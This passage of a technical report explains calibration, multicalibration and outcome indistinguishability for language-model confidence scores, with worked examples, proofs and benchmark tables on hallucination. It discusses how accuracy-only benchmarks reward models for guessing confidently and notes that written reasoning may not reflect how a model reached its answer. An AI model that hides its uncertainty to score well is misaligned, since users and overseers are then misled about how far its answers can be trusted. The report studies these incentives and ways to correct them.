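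A performative omnipredictor also doesn't ensure that public announcements are accurate. Suppose that announcing a failure probability of 0 for every bank leads 5% of them to fail, while announcing 0.1 leads 10% to fail. The predictor may predict both rates correctly, but a regulator who wants as few failures as possible will announce 0, which understates the risk. Someone who cares only about the announcement's squared error will also choose 0, because its expected error is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the perfectly calibrated 0.1. A later section covers one possible remedy, training that keeps a predictor indifferent to its effects.

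### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a language model gives every answer a confidence score of 0.8. A fifth of the questions are medical, and the model gets half of those right and 87.5% of the others. Overall, 80% of its answers are right, so the scores are calibrated. A hospital then adopts the model, and four fifths of the questions there are medical. Only 57.5% of the answers are now right, so the scores are 0.225 too high on average.

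The developer could have detected this problem in the original data by giving more weight to medical questions. Let $w(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in the new population divided by its probability in the old one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,o-p(x)\,]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,(o-p(x))\,].$$

Here $w$ is 4 for medical questions and 1/4 for the rest. The right side is 0.2 × 4 × (0.5 − 0.8) + 0.8 × 0.25 × (0.875 − 0.8) = −0.225, which matches the error at the hospital. If the test class includes $w$, this quantity has to be small before anyone uses the predictor at the hospital. Scores of 0.5 for medical questions and 0.875 for the others would make it zero, and their average would be right for any mix of the two.

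Kim, Kern and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 under the name universal adaptability. The usual method, propensity reweighting, estimates $w$ from samples of both populations and uses it to reweight the old outcomes, so each new population needs a new estimate. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that Kim and colleagues showed a single predictor can compete with the best reweighting function in a stated class if it is multiaccurate for that class. The developer doesn't have to know which shift will happen, only that it belongs to what *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes as a broad class of unknown shifts. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites recent work in which multicalibrated predictors did as well as the usual reweighting methods, and often better, overall and within subgroups.

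Kim and Perdomo extend the guarantee to decisions by multiplying each loss by each weight function in the class. In any single case, the weight scales every decision's loss equally, so the best decision stays the same. Users can therefore follow the same rule without knowing that the population has changed.

Large population shifts can magnify small errors. If a group grows from a hundredth of the population to half of it, its weight is 50, so an error that averaged 0.01 over the original population can average 0.5 over the new one. In Kim and Perdomo's construction, the bound on the predictor's size grows with the square of the largest weight.

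The guarantee does not cover shifts outside the class. Suppose half of the medical questions are about drug interactions, and the model gets 20% of those right and 80% of the other medical questions. A score of 0.5 is correct for medical questions on average. But if the hospital asks only about drug interactions, the score is 0.3 too high, and a test class that only distinguishes medical from non-medical questions would not have detected this error. If some type of question never appeared in the old data, reweighting that data cannot account for it.

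Reweighting also assumes that $p^*(x)$ stays the same for each case. If new research changes the correct answer to an old question, the old answer becomes wrong even though the mix of questions hasn't changed. Kim and Perdomo also exclude situations where the predictions change the population. For example, people might stop asking the kinds of question that get low scores.

### When anything can change from one case to the next

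Online multicalibration drops the assumption of a fixed population. In each of $T$ rounds, the forecaster sees a case $x_t$, announces $p_t$ and then learns the outcome $o_t$. An opponent may choose the cases and outcomes. The forecaster's total error is

$$\max_{S\in\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_v\ \Bigl|\sum_{t:\,x_t\in S,\ p_t=v}(p_t-o_t)\Bigr|.$$

The best algorithms keep this to about $T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{C}|}$, so the average error per round shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. With 63 million groups, $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{C}|}$ is only about 4.

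| Goal | Total error | Average after 1,000 rounds | Average after 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration, best possible | Between $T^{0.544}$ and slightly less than $T^{2/3}$ | 0.04 to 0.1 | 0.002 to 0.01 |
| Multicalibration, worst case | $T^{2/3}$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Multicalibration, easy sequences | $T^{1/2}$ | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The last row comes from *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026), which gives a single algorithm that achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate in the worst case and does better on easy sequences.

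*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains where the exponent 2/3 comes from. The minimax theorem lets us analyse the game as if the forecaster knew the chance of a yes in each round. Suppose there are a million rounds and the forecaster rounds each chance to the nearest hundredth. Rounding adds an error of at most about 0.01 per round, or 10,000 in total. If each of the 100 scores comes up 10,000 times, random variation makes the number of yes outcomes at each score differ from its expected value by around 100, which adds about 10,000 across all the scores. Using fewer scores would increase the rounding error, and using more would increase the error from random variation. For $T$ rounds, the best number of scores is about $T^{1/3}$, which makes both errors about $T^{2/3}$.

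With plain calibration, a forecaster can slightly reduce its calibration error by deliberately announcing wrong numbers. Suppose it has rained on 60 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.5, which leaves an error of 10. The forecaster can cancel this error by announcing 0.5 on 20 days that are certain to be dry. To prove that such tricks can't beat the $T^{2/3}$ rate for multicalibration, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* uses cases whose descriptions reveal the true chance, and groups the rounds by whether the forecast is well above that chance, well below it or close to it. Misleading forecasts build up error in one of the first two groups, while accurate ones build up random error in the third.

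These groups depend on the forecast as well as the case. If the groups depend only on the case and their number stays fixed as $T$ grows, running a separate forecaster for each combination of groups achieves multicalibration at the same rate as plain calibration. But if the number of groups grows even as slowly as $\log^3 T$, the rate returns to $T^{2/3}$.

Rates also depend on how errors are combined across scores. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) obtains a rate of $T^{1/2}$ for cases drawn at random, but it counts only the largest error at any single score. After a million rounds, an error of 1,000 at each of 100 scores would count as 1,000 by that measure and 100,000 by the sum used here.

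Some of these algorithms belong to a family that *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes as making predictions by correcting past mistakes. For each candidate forecast, one such procedure adds up the past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases with similar forecasts. It then announces a candidate for which the weighted errors sum to zero. If the total for a candidate forecast of 1 still indicates underestimation, it announces 1.

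For tests that change gradually with the score, this procedure's guarantee holds even if the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also covers a public that reacts to forecasts. Perdomo uses the procedure to build the performative predictor described earlier. He runs it for $n$ rounds while people react, saves the forecasting rule from each round, and picks one of those rules at random for every new case. With 100 tests and a million rounds, the error on each test is at most about 0.02 with 95% confidence, if new cases come from the same population and people keep reacting the same way.

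A good average over a million rounds doesn't show that the next answer is reliable. An average error of 0.01 allows a total error of 10,000. Suppose a faulty update makes a language model get 8,000 answers in a row wrong, all with a confidence score of 0.95. That adds 7,600 to the total, so the guarantee could still hold. An online algorithm would lower the scores as it received feedback on the mistakes, but the first people to ask after the update would still see high scores on wrong answers. If it takes a year to find out whether an answer was right, everyone who asks during that year could see them too.

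## Text that cannot be told from its source can still be false

Developers first train a language model to continue documents, so one natural test is whether its text can be told apart from those documents. So far in this report, Nature has meant the process that makes an answer right or wrong. In this test, Nature is the process that writes the documents, and a model can match either process without matching the other.

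Let $c$ be a prompt, $t$ the text that follows it in the source, and $\tilde t$ the text that the model writes instead. The model's text is indistinguishable from its source, up to $\varepsilon$, if

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(c,t)=1]-\Pr[A(c,\tilde t)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } A \text{ in } \mathcal{A}.$$

The requirement for truth is ordinary outcome indistinguishability (OI), where each case is a prompt and an answer, and the outcome is whether the answer is true.

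Suppose 70% of the source documents that name the capital of Australia give Canberra and 30% give Sydney. A model that writes the two names at the same rates matches the source exactly. No distinguisher can do better than chance at telling its text from the source's, even with unlimited computing power and the correct answer. A fact-checking program would flag 30% of the answers from each as false.

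The model's text probabilities don't work as probabilities of truth, because a distinguisher can tell the outcomes they simulate from real ones. Suppose "Canberra" gets a 0.7 chance of being true and "Sydney" gets 0.3. A distinguisher can output 1 when "Canberra" is marked true or "Sydney" is marked false. It outputs 1 on every real outcome and on 70% of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.3.

True text can also fail to match its source. A model that always writes "Canberra" is always right, but a distinguisher that checks for "Sydney" has an advantage of 0.3 against its text. A system can pass both kinds of test only if it imitates the source and reports the truth separately, for example by copying the source's text and attaching a score of 1 to "Canberra" and 0 to "Sydney".

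### Outcomes richer than yes or no

The truth of an answer is a yes-or-no outcome, but the text after a prompt can take a vast number of forms. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bernoulli*, extend OI to such outcomes. Their predictor $M$ gives each case a whole probability distribution $M(x)$, and a simulated outcome is a random draw from it. Generative OI requires

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,o;M(x))=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde o;M(x))=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } A \text{ in } \mathcal{A}.$$

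The distinguisher receives the case, one outcome and the full predicted distribution.

The learning algorithm again corrects the predictor whenever some distinguisher succeeds. If the distinguisher outputs 1 too rarely on simulated outcomes, the algorithm multiplies the probability of every outcome that makes it output 1 by $e^{\eta}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if two cities each start at 50%, one correction towards "Canberra" with $\eta=0.2$ raises its probability to 55%. The amount of data needed stays modest, but rescaling can require a sum over every possible outcome, which is impractical for long texts.

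A predictor can avoid this by reporting only a summary, such as the mean and variance of a patient's stay in hospital. But this makes the equivalence with multicalibration subtler. With yes-or-no outcomes, the fraction of yeses in a group estimates the group's average probability. The variance of a group's outcomes, however, need not match the average of its members' variances. Suppose half of all patients are certain to stay 2 days and the other half 10. Each patient's variance is 0, but the variance of the pooled stays is 16.

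Dwork and colleagues prove an equivalence for statistics that "linearize", meaning that the average of the individual values equals the value for the pooled outcomes. The equivalence also requires the distinguishers to respond to outcomes only through the predicted statistic. The mean linearizes, but the variance does so only among cases with the same mean, so the distinguishers also need to see the predicted mean. Otherwise, a predictor can pass by reporting a variance of 0 for everyone, because the records could have come from a world in which each patient's stay was fixed in advance.

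### What next-token training achieves

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training minimises the next-token loss, the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that minimising this loss can be enough to make longer passages indistinguishable from the source.

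The test cuts a source document at a random position, and the model continues from there. The distinguisher reads everything before the cut and the next $k$ tokens, which come from either the document or the model. The distinguisher's advantage is an average over documents and cuts.

The theorem is about recurrent neural networks, which read text in order and carry a working memory forward. The distinguishers are also recurrent networks, with at most $\ell$ nodes and running time at most $\tau$. If the developer tries two suitably chosen model sizes and minimises the next-token loss at each, then with probability at least 0.9 the result is a model against which no such distinguisher has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The bounds on the model are

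$$\text{size}=O\!\left(\frac{k^2(\ell+k)}{\varepsilon^4}\right),\qquad \text{running time}=\tau\cdot(k2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)} .$$

Neither depends on the length of the document.

The proof turns a successful distinguisher into a better model. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 more often on the model's text, with advantage $\alpha$. Lowering the probability of the passages it flags reduces the loss per token by at least $\alpha^2/(4k)$, and a somewhat larger network can include this correction. So if moving to the larger size lowers the best possible loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$, no distinguisher can have an advantage above $\varepsilon$. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that threshold is 0.00025. The loss can't fall below zero, so drops this large happen at only a limited number of sizes, and a size chosen at random from a long enough range probably avoids them, without anyone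 having to find a distinguisher.

With $k=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and distinguishers of 1,000 nodes, the size bound is about a billion nodes, ignoring constants. The running-time bound is about $10^{4010}$ times the distinguishers' running time. Some slowness may be unavoidable, because checking text can be much easier than writing it. For example, after the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", a distinguisher only has to multiply the numbers that follow, but the model has to find them.

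Cao and Vempala mention factuality as one property a distinguisher might check. But the theorem only keeps the model's error rate close to the source's. If 30% of the source's answers are wrong and a small enough distinguisher can recognise them, then at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the model's error rate can be anywhere from 20% to 40%. With an error-free source, it could be at most 10%. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss over the whole source, which a developer with a finite collection of documents can't ensure.

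### Facts that appear only once

A finite collection leaves facts out, and this alone can lead to false claims. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Their argument concerns arbitrary claims that no rule can settle, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. It has five premises:

1. The training documents are independent draws from one fixed source, and each contains at most one such claim.
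2. Every claim in the source is true.
3. Far more of the possible claims are false than true.
4. After someone has read the training documents, all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, and their expected frequencies in the source are equal.
5. The model is calibrated as a text generator. Among the claims that it writes with probability $z$, the average frequency in the source is also $z$.

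A model that only repeated its training documents would never write a false claim, but it would violate the fifth premise. It would give probability 0 to all unseen claims, although some of them occur in the source. A calibrated model therefore has to put some probability on unseen claims. Nearly all of them are false, by the third premise, and the model can't distinguish the true ones from the rest, by the fourth.

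To estimate how much probability this involves, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The share of future documents that will contain an unseen fact is roughly the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{false claims}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

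where $n$ is the number of training documents. Suppose a model trains on a million lunch reports, half of which state a fact that appears nowhere else, and false claims outnumber facts by a million to one. If the model is perfectly calibrated in this sense, at least 49% of the lunch claims it writes are false. For birthdays, however, each person has only 364 wrong dates for one right date, so the third term alone is 0.82 and this bound says almost nothing.

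The argument also doesn't explain every kind of false claim. The title of a published book usually appears many times in the training documents, and arithmetic follows rules, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about either. They also say hallucination isn't inevitable, because later training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this framework has no independent notion of truth. A claim counts as a fact if it has a positive probability of appearing in the source, so "Sydney" would count as one in the Australian example. Kalai and Vempala say that one could specify the facts separately without changing their results, but an error that the source repeats would then add to the hallucination rate.

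Das and Srivastava also ask whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that the model writes a claim absent from its training data. Since all unseen claims are equally likely to be true,

$$\text{expected hallucination rate}=\text{innovation rate}\times\text{expected share of unseen claims that are false}.$$

If 10% of a model's claims are new, and false unseen claims outnumber true ones by a thousand to one, then about 9.99% of its claims are false, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also makes fewer new claims. More training data won't remove the problem as long as the model keeps making new claims. But this depends heavily on the fourth premise, because a model that can work out new truths, as in arithmetic, can make new claims without hallucinating.

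In the controlled simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved hallucination in some runs while making the model less calibrated.

### Writing true text is harder than recognising it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to all kinds of errors, and to models that answer prompts or reply "I don't know". They compare writing text with the easier task of classifying text as valid or not.

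Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Half of the test cases are draws from an error-free source, and half are random members of $E$. We can use any language model as a classifier by labelling a text valid if the model would write it with probability above $1/|E|$. Let $T$ be the set of texts above that threshold, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the probability that the model writes a text in $T$ and the probability that the source does. Then

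$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Twice the misclassification rate equals the source's probability of writing a text outside $T$, plus the share of errors that lie inside $T$.
2. The model writes each error inside $T$ with probability above $1/|E|$. So the share of errors inside $T$ is at most the model's probability of writing one of them.
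3. The source's probability of writing a text outside $T$ is at most the model's plus $\delta$. The model's consists of its probability of writing an error there and its probability of writing a valid text there, which is at most $|V|/|E|$.

The new bound is much more informative for birthdays. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear exactly once, then with 99% probability a model with $\delta=0$ makes errors at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that gets close to this limit.

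"Calibration" has different meanings in these results. The table compares a model that copies the 70/30 source with one that always writes "Canberra", using each model's text probabilities as its confidence that a claim is true.

| What has to match | Error if the model copies the source | Error if it always writes "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing a claim and its frequency in the source (Kalai and Vempala) | 0 | 0.3 |
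| Total probability of texts above one threshold, in the model and in the source (Kalai and colleagues) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Stated probability that a claim is true and the fraction that are true (ordinary calibration) | 0.3 | 0 |

The theorems therefore don't imply that a system with calibrated confidence must make things up. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors and can correctly attach a confidence of 1 to every answer, but it predicts ordinary text very badly. A chart that both papers reprint shows that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy better before reinforcement learning than after, but Kalai and Vempala note that this, too, isn't the kind of calibration in their theorem.

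### Why later training may not remove the guesses

After learning to predict text, a model goes through further training meant to reduce false claims. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests undermine this goal. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this kind of scoring.

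Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

They also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject the remedy.

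Their proposed solution is to state the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining earns 0, a model that has probability $r$ of being right expects

$$r-(1-r)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{r-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, so it should answer only when $r$ is above $t$. At $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model can also guess freely when the question says that errors cost nothing, and under such instructions GPT-5-mini becomes more accurate than o4-mini.

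A model scores better under this rule when it accurately estimates how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model estimates its chance at 80% on questions it gets right 60% of the time. With a penalty of 3 points, its estimate implies an average gain of 0.2 points per answer, but it loses 0.6 on average.

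## Multicalibrated confidence scores for language model answers

When a model overestimates its chance of being right, correcting its confidence scores afterwards is usually cheaper than retraining it. The correction requires answers already marked right or wrong. Ordinary recalibration applies one correction to all questions. Multicalibration corrects the scores within each of many groups, so that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time on medical questions as well as on average.

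### From an answer to a corrected score

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the method to language models. It has six steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions.
2. A program gives each answer an initial score. One way is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. If the model's next word is "True" with probability 0.6 and "False" with probability 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.
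3. A person or a marking program labels each answer right or wrong.
4. The developer chooses groups of questions or answers.
5. The patching algorithm described earlier finds gaps inside these groups and corrects the scores.
6. The developer tests the corrected scores on labelled answers that played no part in the corrections.

When a user asks a new question, the program computes the initial score, works out which groups the case belongs to, and applies the stored corrections. It doesn't need a label for the new answer.

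Detommaso and colleagues deliberately don't define "hallucination". They assume that someone has labelled a modest number of answers as good or bad by whatever standard suits the application. The corrected score is the probability that an answer would be labelled good, so if the labeller favoured answers that sound plausible, the score predicts plausibility.

Their experiments measure calibration inside a group $S$ by the squared calibration error

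$$\sum_v \Pr[p(x)=v\mid x\in S]\,\bigl(v-\mathbb{E}[o\mid x\in S,\ p(x)=v]\bigr)^2 .$$

This is the calibration part of the Brier score, computed for the group alone. Its square root is a typical gap between the confidence score and the fraction of answers that are correct, so a squared error of 0.01 means a gap of about 0.1.

### Making groups out of prompts

A prompt is only text, without listed attributes like the age and job in a bank's records of its applicants. Grouping prompts still matters, because a model may do well on some kinds of question and badly on others. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about academic citations for theorems. These errors can cancel, leaving the scores calibrated on average.

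One way to make groups is to cluster the prompts. A program turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering method then finds clusters of prompts with similar embeddings and gives each prompt a degree of membership in every cluster, so a question about medical regulations can belong to both a medical and a legal group.

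The developer can also ask a language model yes-or-no questions about the prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous or requires high-school knowledge. Each question defines a group that people can understand, and adding another group only takes another question. But every new prompt then needs extra calls to the model, whose answers may be wrong. For their experiments, Detommaso and colleagues had a model list 23 overlapping categories, including "algebra" and "common misconceptions", and then asked which categories each prompt belonged to.

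Clusters can match recognisable subjects fairly well. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found 39 clusters in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. One cluster contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions they checked and 28 of the 31 college chemistry questions. About 38% of the questions belonged to more than one cluster.

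### How much the groups added at first

Detommaso and colleagues tested StableBeluga-13B, Flan-T5-base, Bloomz-7b1 and Mistral-7B, all small and old models by 2026 standards. They took questions from six question-answering datasets, using 80% of the data to fit the corrections and 20% to test them. The table shows Brier scores averaged over the four models, using the True/False score and clusters of prompts.

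| Method | BigBench | MMLU | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.261 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.280 |
| Binning, no groups | 0.244 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| Scaling, no groups | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| Multiaccuracy | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.205 | 0.173 | 0.198 |
| Original patching | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
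| Modified patching | 0.242 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.197 |

Binning replaces each score with the fraction of correct answers among those with similar scores. Scaling fits one smooth curve to all the scores. The multiaccuracy method is a logistic regression on the initial score and the groups.

The raw scores are so poor that giving 0.5 to every answer, for a Brier score of 0.25, would beat the raw average on all six datasets. Most of the improvement comes from recalibrating without groups. On MMLU, scaling alone lowers the error by 0.076, and the best method with groups lowers it by a further 0.004, the largest extra gain in the table.

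On MathQA, four of the methods reach about 0.173, and each correctly classifies 77.8% of answers as right or wrong. A constant score would do equally well, since 0.778 × 0.222 is also about 0.173. This suggests the raw scores contained almost no information about which answers were right, and calibration can't add information that the scores and groups lack.

Using groups helps more when we measure calibration within each topic. On MMLU, with groups from the model's own categories, the raw scores on law questions had a typical gap of 0.36. Scaling reduced it to 0.098 and modified patching to 0.092. For security questions, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.19 with scaling and 0.15 with modified patching. Modified patching had a lower error than scaling in all 16 topics, though often only slightly. The only topic where it did worse than the raw scores was miscellaneous questions, where the typical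 gap rose from 0.16 to 0.17.

### Patches that fit noise

The original patching algorithm did worse than binning without groups on all six datasets. A patch helps only if the algorithm estimates the gap well, and a narrow range of scores inside a small group may contain too few answers for that.

Detommaso and colleagues made three changes:

- They patch all the scores in a group above or below a threshold, instead of one narrow range. Suppose a group has 200 answers spread evenly over ten ranges. If about half the answers are right, the fraction right has a standard error of 0.11 in one range but 0.05 in the lower half of the scores.
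- They replace the constant shift with $\sigma(a+b\,\mathrm{logit}\,p)$, where $\mathrm{logit}\,p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\sigma$ is the function that reverses it. With $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.75 and a score of 0.6 falls to 0.55. This corrects overconfidence at high scores without moving lower ones as far.
- They stop when squared error on separate validation data no longer falls, or when the next patch would affect too few answers.

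Most of the improvement came from patching above and below thresholds. On TruthfulQA, this change alone reduced the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.204, and all three changes together reduced it to 0.202. Using the new formula without the larger sets made results worse on five of the six datasets.

Under a mild continuity condition, if the error is zero on every set of scores below a threshold, it is also zero at every single score. When small errors are allowed, these threshold sets give a weaker guarantee than single scores do. Like proper calibration, that guarantee is often enough for a user who accepts every answer above some threshold.

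### Groups based on the written reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Fedorova and colleagues use features of this text to define additional groups. They distinguish groups on which a provider needs reliable scores, such as medical questions, from groups that are worth including only because they reveal errors.

Their example comes from computer-security questions in MMLU. After patching by topic, 87 answers (a count inferred from their percentages) had scores between 70% and 80%. The scores looked well calibrated, because they averaged 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But in 34 cases the reasoning had treated at least two answers as plausible, and only 50.0% of those 34 final answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The average score was about 76% in both groups. A 40-point difference is hard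 to attribute to chance even with so few answers, although they selected this case as an illustration.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on four benchmarks. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, while TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers. The model gave one answer to each question, and a separate call produced the True/False score. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, then answered ten questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty about the answer, corrected an earlier claim, checked a step by a second method, or left a contradiction unresolved. Gemma was given only the reasoning, without the original question, the correct answer or the confidence score.

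The next table gives Brier scores on about 3,000 to 4,000 held-out answers per benchmark. The constant row is calculated from the model's accuracy, which was 83% on MMLU, 75% on MMLU-Pro, 62% on TriviaQA and 21% on PopQA.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Overall accuracy given to every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
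| Binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, binning the initial score is barely better than giving every answer the same number, and most of the useful information comes from the groups, especially the reasoning groups. PopQA is the exception, since topics help more than reasoning there. The corrected scores have standard errors of 0.003 to 0.004, so the 0.005 gain from adding reasoning on PopQA is the least certain of the four.

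Part of the gain depends on which model labels the reasoning. When Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning, adding the new groups lowered the Brier score by about 5% to 9%. A method that needed much less compute used no labelling model and instead grouped answers by the length of the reasoning and by how often it contained phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". This lowered the error by 7% to 9% on three benchmarks, but by only about 1% on PopQA.

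The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but Fedorova and colleagues only need features of the text to correlate with errors in the scores. They also keep the corrected scores out of training, so training doesn't reward reasoning that raises them. But a new version of the model might express doubt in different circumstances, and the old corrections could then stop working.

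Adding groups doesn't always lower the final squared error. Fedorova and colleagues prove that it can do so only if some patch on a new group is worth more than the best patch on the old groups, or if the finished predictor is still miscalibrated on a new group. Neither condition guarantees an improvement, because the algorithm always takes the most valuable patch first.

Their counterexample has three equally common types of answer. Type A is always right, type B is always wrong and type C is right 60% of the time. The three types start with scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains A and B, the algorithm corrects their scores to 1 and 0, leaves C at 0.2, and ends with a Brier score of 0.133. With a second group containing every answer, the most valuable first patch raises A and C to 0.8, the score B already has. The remaining errors partly cancel, so the predictor satisfies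 the example's very loose stopping rule, and the algorithm stops with a worse Brier score of 0.32.

### Small groups and the cost of labels

A predictor can still have large calibration errors in small groups after multicalibration. With both topic and reasoning groups, the worst PopQA topic had a squared calibration error of 0.096, which is a typical gap of 0.31 between confidence and accuracy. Patching by topic alone gave almost the same result, and binning without groups gave a gap of 0.66.

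Some of these gaps may be noise in the test. A topic could be as small as 1% of the data, or about 41 held-out PopQA answers. If those answers were spread over ten score ranges and the outcomes had an average variance of 0.16, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would show a squared error of about 10 × 0.16/41 = 0.039, equivalent to a typical gap of about 0.2.

More labels would resolve this, but collecting them takes a lot of work. Measuring a rate near one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 labelled answers. The 39 MMLU topics and ten score ranges make 390 combinations. If these were all equally common and none overlapped, auditing them all would take 39,000 labels, or 3,250 hours of work at five minutes per answer. Overlapping topics reduce the number of labels needed, but rare score ranges increase it.

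Benchmarks avoid most of this labeling work because they come with answer keys. For real conversations, Fedorova and colleagues suggest that another language model could supply the labels, though they advise caution. If labels arrive gradually as people use the system, the developer could use online multicalibration instead.

### Using the corrections on new tasks

The corrections apply to questions like those in the labelled set. Detommaso and colleagues state that their guarantees don't hold for prompts designed to cause errors. Ordinary changes of subject can also make the corrections less reliable.

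Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on each of their four benchmarks and tested them on the other three, giving twelve combinations. Corrections that used both topics and reasoning beat those that used only topics in all twelve, and those that used only reasoning did better still in eleven. This makes sense because "the reasoning expresses uncertainty" means much the same thing in any subject, whereas a new question may not fit any of the old topics.

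Here are the Brier scores for four of the combinations.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Raw score | Topics | Topics and reasoning | Fitted on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.432 | 0.269 | 0.112 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.468 | 0.259 | 0.109 |

The corrections transfer well between the two similar benchmarks but poorly between PopQA, where the model is right 21% of the time, and MMLU, where it is right 83% of the time. Corrections from PopQA push the MMLU scores far too low, making them worse than they were without correction.

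But beating the raw scores isn't a demanding standard. In five of the twelve combinations, including both transfers between PopQA and MMLU, the transferred corrections do worse than using the model's overall accuracy on the new benchmark as the confidence score for every answer. A developer could estimate that accuracy by labelling a few hundred of the new answers.

The method can predict outcomes other than correctness. Fedorova and colleagues applied it to BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether each response was unsafe, and the reasoning groups were based on that reasoning. Patching by topic lowered the Brier score from 0.166 to 0.107. Adding the ten original reasoning questions lowered it only to 0.106. Five more questions, such as whether the reasoning described a concrete way the response could cause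 harm, lowered it to 0.102, but the squared calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106.

### Well-calibrated scores that tell users little

Comparing groups by calibration error alone can mislead. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) scored true and false statements in eight languages. Its method compares how likely a model is to produce a statement when told that it is factual and when told that it isn't, and converts the ratio into a probability.

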